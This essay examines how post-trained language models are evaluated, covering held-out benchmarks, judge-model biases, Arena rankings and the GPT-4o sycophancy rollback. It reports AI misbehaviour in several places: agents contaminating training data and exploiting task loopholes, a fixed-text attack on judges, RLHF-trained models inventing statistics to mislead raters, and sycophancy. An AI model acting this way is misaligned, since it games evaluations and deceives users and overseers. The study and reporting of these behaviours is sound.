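Others look for the cause in the training process. Shao and colleagues conjecture that clipping, a feature of the algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, favours answers the model was already likely to give. Chen and colleagues dispute this and point instead to the model's starting accuracy, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Another proposal is that training makes the model more confident in its answers.

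A follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which leaked test questions can't fully explain. The study compared a checkpoint of OLMo 2, Ai2's previous model, from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to add more curated, task-focused data. Both checkpoints then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Starting accuracy affects which answers a model writes, but here the answers were identical, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

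The model didn't even need real questions. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every question with random tokens and kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. Under random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. (The best of 32 is itself a selected number, though sampling noise could hardly produce a jump of 48 points.)

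Mao and colleagues conclude that these models had an ability that wasn't fully reflected in their performance, and that almost any training in the right setting can bring it out. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. The large gains appeared only after the developers had added task-focused data, so training on problems that resemble the test may still be part of the explanation.

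A higher maths score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the reward. A developer can check by repeating the training with random rewards and comparing the results. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the Olmo 3 base model. Random rewards didn't improve its score on any benchmark they tested, and they took this as evidence that their decontamination had worked. The result makes it more likely that the gains under real rewards came from those rewards. It is weaker evidence that the data was clean, because nobody has shown that a contaminated model always improves under random rewards.

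### How a new test becomes a development test

Ai2 has continued to set tests aside since Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) recommends that all developers declare which tests guided development and which were held out, and reports that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones. For Olmo 3's base model, Ai2 held out four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard and LBPP, a coding test. For long documents, it used one test during development and held out another.

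The four benchmarks were held out only while the team was building the base model. BIG-Bench Hard was also in the suite that guided Olmo 3's post-training, so it was a development evaluation for the finished assistant. The report names no held-out set for post-training comparable to Tülu 3's seven tests.

IFBench is another example. Pyatkin and colleagues published this set of new constraints in 2025, after finding that models did much worse on unfamiliar constraints than on those in IFEval. They also published a separate set of constraints for training. Later that year, the Olmo team used constraints from this training set in its reinforcement learning and included IFBench itself among its ordinary post-training benchmarks. Longer reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1.

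That is a real achievement, because the constraints in the test are different from those in the training data. But the team knew the IFBench scores while developing the model, and trained on data designed to go with the test. Qwen 3 32B, which came out before IFBench existed, scored 37.3. Some of the 31-point difference reflects better instruction-following and some reflects preparation for this kind of test, but the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

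AI agents now do post-training too, and some know from the start which test will be used. In PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues introduced in 2026, an agent gets a limited budget to improve a base model's score on a given benchmark. It does the research, produces the training data and writes the code. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) tried newer agents on the task and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average over seven benchmarks from 18.9 to 35.7. Nearly half of that gain came from BFCL, a test of calling software functions, where the score rose from 1.7 to 55.1. Base models probably do so badly on BFCL because they don't know the required format, which is quick to learn. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the score rose only from 5.1 to 7.9.

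Rank and colleagues also recorded agents contaminating their training data and exploiting loopholes in the task. This setup encourages both, because an agent that knows the benchmark's name can look for its questions or write thousands that resemble them, and either raises the target score. Only a test that the agent doesn't know about would show whether the model has learned the broader skill.

Aiming at one score can also be a poor way to raise it. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* compares two systems in which an agent repeatedly trains and tests a model. One agent saw only the overall score on its target benchmark, and its progress soon stalled. The other could also look at types of error, harder questions and related tests, and it reached an average of 73.7 over eight target benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the first. Both averages are somewhat too high because they use the checkpoints that scored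 best on those same benchmarks, but choosing among a few dozen checkpoints would normally inflate a score by much less than the 7.3-point difference.

### Why a reused test can still rank models

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, has argued that a test often still has value after thousands of researchers have used it for years, though in theory it should be worthless. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test sets secret, but machine-learning researchers published them online, and the field still made progress.

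Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image recognition. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes his 2025 book of the same name. It notes that more than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. CIFAR-10 still ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet, a much bigger test. Researchers also built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. But accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones.

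Selection inflates scores, but rankings stay about right if every score is inflated by a similar amount. For example, if two teams each pick the best of 20 checkpoints, and the noise is the same for both, both scores are about 1.7 points too high and the difference between them is about right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* treats the statistical case against benchmarks and the practical case for them as both correct, since people use the numbers for different purposes. An old test can still help a developer choose the better of two similar checkpoints, but its score isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model will be right for its users.

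Hardt thinks language-model rankings are less safe. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and some have seen far more material like the test than others. In a 2024 paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". It can put a weaker model ahead because that model is better prepared, even without cheating or copied questions. Hardt also warns that rankings averaged over many different tasks can be unstable, so adding a weak model may change the order at the top.

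Tülu 3 may be an example of unequal preparation. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.2 on the development tests, excluding safety, which the unseen tests don't cover. Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model averaged 61.8. The order reversed on the unseen tests, where Tülu 3 averaged 34.2 and Meta's model averaged 36.4. Lambert and colleagues point out that Meta may have used some of those tests in development, but it can't have used IFEval-OOD, which was new. Tülu 3 still went from 1.8 points ahead on IFEval to 1.8 behind on IFEval-OOD, although gaps that small could partly be noise.

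Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This allows a fairer comparison between base models or between two pretraining recipes. It is less useful to a developer about to release an assistant, because the extra fine-tuning changes the model, and users will get the version without it.

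## How is preference measured on held-out prompts?

To measure preference, a developer has the new model and a comparison model answer the same held-out prompts. A person or a judge model sees the two answers side by side, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons the new model wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

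AlpacaEval 2, which Tülu 3's developers consulted during training, automates all of this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 on four prompts, for example, would give a win rate of 55%.

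A developer can train on public test prompts without knowing it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *HREF* that a popular collection of real chatbot conversations, which developers may train on, contains a significant part of AlpacaEval's data. Their own benchmark, also called HREF, has 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, and they keep the test portion secret. HREF was the only preference test among Tülu 3's seven unseen benchmarks.

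### Ratings for more than two models

A win rate depends on the opponent, so 60% against a weak model may mean less than 45% against a strong one. To put many models on one scale, researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model. It uses the same formula as a reward model's training, with each model's overall strength in place of an answer's score. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to points, so that a model's chance of winning depends on its lead in points:

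P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 75 of 100 with C, but A and C are never compared directly. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's odds against C are 75 to 25, or 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 4.5, a win rate of about 82%. In Elo points, A is 70 ahead of B and B is 191 ahead of C, so A is 261 ahead of C.

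That prediction assumes that preferences are consistent across opponents. They may not be, for example if C is good at the one kind of task where A is poor. The formula also needs a fair sample of each model's results.

A gap in rating points can look large even when the higher-rated model would win only modestly more often. The best-known ratings come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboard, includes an example with votes released in July 2025. The first-placed model has 1,124 points and the tenth has 1,061, so the first would beat the tenth in about 59% of comparisons.

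### A judge that took no part in training

Testing on new prompts isn't enough if the judge is the same model that supplied the reward. If that model scores longer answers higher and the assistant has learned to pad its answers, its padded answers to new prompts will score highly too. The win rate will rise, but only as evidence that the behavior rewarded in training carries over to new prompts. A different judge with the same bias would give the same result.

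*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses a design that guards against this. Plaut trained four open models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated agent tasks, such as freeing space on a user's disk without deleting anything important. Two evaluator models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, each scored 3,888 recorded attempts for safety and for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. Plaut built separate DPO training sets from each evaluator's scores, using only pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least two points.

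Plaut then swapped the evaluators. Qwen graded the models trained on GPT-5 mini's scores, and GPT-5 mini graded those trained on Qwen's. Both used the 72 tasks left out of training, and the reported results are averages over both directions and three random splits of the tasks. If a model had only learned a quirk of one evaluator, there would be no reason to expect higher scores from the other. The test scores tasks one at a time instead of comparing pairs, but the same swap would work for win rates.

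Swapping evaluators can't remove a quirk that both share, and judge models share many. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed answers and prompts in ways that shouldn't have affected the verdict. They compared ordinary judge models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The two kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95.

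The Tülu 3 tests were only partly independent by this standard. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for training, and the AlpacaEval judge was another OpenAI model. HREF's judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, did not label the training pairs, but it and Tülu 3 are built on the same family of base models.

### Longer answers

Dubois and colleagues showed how easily length could change the original AlpacaEval score. They told models either to be as concise as possible or to answer with as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates before and after a correction for length:

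| Tested model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

The correction is meant to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It begins with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

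P(m beats b) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction term)

The model term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and the coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. The instruction term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

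For example, suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, ignoring the instruction term. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The sum is 0.41, which gives the model a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term the chance is 45%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting answers short wherever the model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues slightly penalize large values of φ. The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

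Corrected win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. Claude 2.1 gains 12 points when told to give detail, compared with 15 before the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of this may not be bias, because a more detailed answer can be more useful. The regression adjusts only for length, so it can't separate useful detail from padding.

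Newer judges penalise padding that an older one rewarded. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo pad one answer in each pair, and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answers. The five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked them down, and often switched to the worse answer when the better one was padded. Penalising padding may be reasonable, since it makes an answer less clear. The experiment doesn't show how the judges treat answers that are longer because they contain more. But a length correction fitted to one judge's verdicts may have the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, for another judge.

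### Order, tone and formatting

Many early judge models favoured an answer because of where it appeared. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 37% of verdicts for one 2024 judge and 21% for another, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent twice. For the 2026 judges, the figure was at most 6%. All eight typed decision models they tested also had the bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. These models are tempting for large tests because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges.

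Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favouring one model on average, but individual verdicts remain noisy. Getting a verdict in each order and averaging the two removes the bias from each comparison, but requires twice as many verdicts.

Human voters are biased too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model, much as AlpacaEval does for length.

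Style is harder to correct because it is part of what people want. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models to compare answers overall and on each of five criteria in *Style Outweighs Substance*. Across the tested models, the style score was almost perfectly correlated with the overall score (0.999 on average over four judges). The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

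They also altered the answers of one strong model and measured how far its overall score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

These numbers need some care because the same judge gave all the scores at once and may have picked a winner first, then given it a high mark for style. The sarcastic tone also affects the whole answer, while the factual error affects one claim. Still, a judge that deducts so little for a serious error will often reward a well-presented wrong answer.

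The 2026 judges are at least as sensitive to tone as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When they rewrote the better answer this way, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the ordinary judges had a similar bias. The original answers in these pairs were equally correct and differed only in clarity, so some rewrites may have made the better answer worse.

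The judges were also less likely to prefer answers with an invented citation, which is hard to call a mistake. But a note claiming that most people preferred one of the answers did not bias any of the 2026 language-model judges.

One way to reduce the effect of style on ratings is to include style in the rating model. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the arena, added answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression. A model then gets less credit for votes that these features can explain. Arena calls this style control. It adjusts only for the features it includes, so a friendly tone or emojis still affect the rating. To measure factual accuracy, a developer is better off using a separate test with an answer key.

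### Related models and empty answers

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarizes 2024 experiments that found this bias in many popular models and across several kinds of task. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognize their own writing, and the models that recognized it more reliably also favoured their own answers more.

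Newer studies described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggest that judges favour not only their own answers but also those of models from the same family and models that behave similarly. This preference isn't always bias, since the related models' answers may really be better. To test for bias, researchers use tasks with checkable answers and see whether the judge prefers a related model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

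This matters whenever a developer trains a model on one company's outputs and uses that company's model as the judge. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from an unrelated model family. Running a second judge from another family shows whether the ranking depends on the first, though both may share the more general biases.

An answer can win without any useful content. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues showed that a fake model that returned the same text to every prompt could get high win rates on popular automatic benchmarks. They wrote the text to exploit the judge's instructions. An ordinary model wouldn't produce it by accident, but training against a judge could lead a model towards similar tricks. Controlling for length doesn't prevent this, because the text doesn't win through its length. Developers can include a useless answer in the test to check the judge, and read a sample of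 the winning answers. Lukassen and colleagues did not test this attack, so their results don't show whether 2026 judges would resist it.

### How closely judges match people

People disagree about which answer is better, so no judge can agree with all of them. For HREF, Lyu and colleagues measured how often a judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. They paired four models' answers to each of 438 instructions with an answer from a fixed baseline, which gave 1,752 pairs. Four people judged every pair. The researchers then left out one person at a time and checked how often the judge and the person left out each matched the most common choice of the other three.

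The judge matched the human majority 69.4% of the time, and individual annotators matched it 67.0% of the time. Choosing at random matched it 48.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer gave 43.1%, and always choosing the shorter one gave 53.2%, so these annotators, unlike the early judges, did not favor longer answers.

The figure of 69.4% is probably a little high, because it combines several methods, and the best one for each category was chosen on the same human judgments that were used to compute the score. In some categories Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers with no reference answer, in others it was also given one written by a person, and in two a program measured which answer was more similar to the human one. The best single method, in which the judge was always given the human answer, reached 67.9%.

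A judge can score higher than the human agreement rate, even though people often describe that rate as a ceiling. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A judge that always picks A will match the majority of three random people about 78% of the time. A random fourth person will match it only about 61% of the time, because that person may belong to the minority. A score above the human one therefore means that the judge is good at predicting the common choice, not that it understands quality better than people do. The judge can also share people's preference for answers that flatter them.

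Agreement of this kind is enough to use a judge model as one more annotator. Any single verdict may be wrong, but a win rate averages hundreds of them. Suppose people prefer the new model's answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the answer they prefer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The measured win rate will be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. This understates the new model's lead but still ranks the two models correctly, and more prompts will make the ranking more certain. If the judge's errors favour one model, more prompts will reduce the random error in the win rate but not the bias.

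Agreement also depends on the task. Individual people matched the majority on 74% of questions about numerical data but on only about 60% of open questions, so a developer should measure agreement on the kinds of prompt the model will be used for. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an earlier study by the makers of Tülu, measured 72% agreement between two annotators, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. That figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because the scoring differs.

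### The arena and Llama 4 Maverick

Arena's main rankings use prompts and votes from visitors instead of judge models. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't train on the exact test questions in advance. They can still tune a model to voters' tastes, as Meta did in April 2025.

When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised the arena score of an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version fell to fifth with style control, and the standard downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model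 to optimize for human preference".

The votes were real, and the people who cast them presumably did like the answers. But the score belonged to a different model from the one that developers could use. Style control removed only part of the advantage, perhaps because it doesn't count emojis or measure tone. (Ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat, since many models had nearly equal scores.)

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the arena before releasing Llama 4. The study covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It argued that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best score, which inflates the result in the same way as choosing the luckiest checkpoint. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena.

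They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly objects that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also says any company could test private variants under a policy published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab doing so in the three months they observed.

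Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree most about how much a developer gains from testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues' simulations give inconsistent estimates of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena replies that the larger figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

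The margins of error suggest an effect somewhere in between for scores based on fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of about ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points too high on average, enough to turn an even match into an apparent win rate of 53%. That could move a model several places in a crowded ranking.

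LMArena is right that this advantage shrinks as new votes come in, because it comes from luck, but an advantage from tuning a model to the voters persists, since new voters have similar tastes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of voters, so the same gain might not appear on the arena itself. Still, the experiment shows that training on arena data can raise a preference score much more than it raises general ability.

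Access to that data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. LMArena disputes their figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9%, but much of this disagreement is about definitions. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights raises Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%.

### The arena's rules in 2026

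Arena has changed its rules since then. Its policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard. A developer can launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the Arena and release versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. If Arena collected votes before the release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

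These rules deal with the substitution in the Maverick case and with much of the luck from testing many variants. But developers can still privately test as many anonymous variants as Arena has room for, and withdraw any of them without publishing the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of variants and for publication of every result. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models, so they can still tune them to voters' preferences.

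The April policy let a developer choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. A model could therefore behave differently on the arena from the public version, even with the same weights. The sentence that allowed developers to choose the system prompt is missing from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers agents.

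Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by what happens during real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. These signals can be misleading too. One of them, steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model earned no credit for getting everything right the first time and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. In September, Arena changed the measure to include every turn it could assess.

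## Can users prefer the worse model?

Users can prefer the worse model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users seemed to like it. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model was too agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or endorsing their plans when a frank answer would serve them better. Preference evaluations can easily miss it because the people rating the model are the ones being flattered.

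### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates to GPT-4o before releasing them. Some tests used fixed sets of prompts, and others used people. The last test was an A/B test, in which the developer gives the new model to a small group of real users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Test before release | What it covered | What it showed |
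|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | generally good results, especially on behaviour |
| Spot checks by expert testers | how the model feels to talk to | some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate results, but they did not stop the release |
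| Small A/B tests | thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | users seemed to like the model |

None of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The only warning was the testers' unease. OpenAI weighed that against the good scores and positive user data and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

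The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

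A small calculation shows how two changes can be harmless separately but not together. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer earns 8 points from the primary reward and 5 from user feedback, and a flattering answer earns 7 and 9. If user feedback makes up 15% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 7.55 to 7.30. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 30%, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1. A test of either change alone would have found nothing wrong. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real proportions.)

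The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had rewarded the model for earning, so it had the same weakness as a judge model that also supplies the reward.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

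In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, and that some updates would first go to volunteers for extra testing.

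### What OpenAI has reported since

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, reported that OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in post-training. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

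The drop in real conversations suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the test set. But the card doesn't say whether the sycophancy score used in training came from the same grader as the test results. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader detects.

OpenAI's later reports focus on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the fixed test conversations, but the Thinking model did better than its predecessor in A/B tests.

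OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which simulated users react to what the model writes, so that a problem can develop over a long conversation. These tests check every reply, whereas the earlier ones checked only the last. On these tests, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no significant change in emotional reliance, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

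The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant cards and the safety sections of the GPT-5.5 Instant card give no sycophancy score. Tests for emotional reliance measure some of the same behavior but could miss a model that praises bad business plans. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

### Answers that look right

People can also prefer a worse answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes this more common. They used two tasks with known solutions so they could compare human approval with correctness.

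In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF. They did not know which answers were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

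Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on this task, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
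|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

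A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, questions how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They examined the code and found that in the question-answering task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check the answers. The model being trained was given only the first few hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but had little chance of making them more accurate.

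Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. The fault was less serious in the programming task, where the length limit had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

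Given the critique, the table is a poor guide to how often a well-built training process would mislead people. When the reward depends on a reliable check of the facts and the model has what it needs to answer, being right can be the easiest way to score well. But the verdicts came from real people, and those verdicts show that approval can rise without answers becoming more correct. This is most likely when neither the reward model nor the raters can check an answer properly. The raters in this study had three minutes for a passage that most people could not read in that time.

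### Ratings for agreeable answers

The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* were trying to find the right answer. People who ask for personal advice may also want to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the user had done about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

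People rated the endorsing version's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. This also harms the other person in the conflict, who has no say in the rating. Participants reported their intentions right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how many apologies the model prevented.

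*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares ratings with accuracy for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had a persona set by the system prompt, which was "objective" (putting accuracy before agreement), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no persona prompt. Naveed and Fain tested each version on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and on TruthfulQA, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the versions.

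| Persona | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No persona prompt | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The objective persona was the most accurate under pressure, but people rated it lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the model with no persona prompt. A developer who chose between those two by satisfaction would pick the one that gave in much more often. MMLU-Pro scores wouldn't show this problem, because the test's questions don't involve a user with an opinion.

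However, neither sycophantic persona received significantly higher ratings than the model with no persona prompt, which was already quite agreeable.

The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers. The prompts also changed the model's tone. Some people may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed. If so, a warmer model could be just as accurate and get better ratings. In a separate experiment on writing emails, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the personas in the quality of the final drafts.

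*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users no longer trusted ChatGPT's judgment because it approved of everything, while others valued the constant support.

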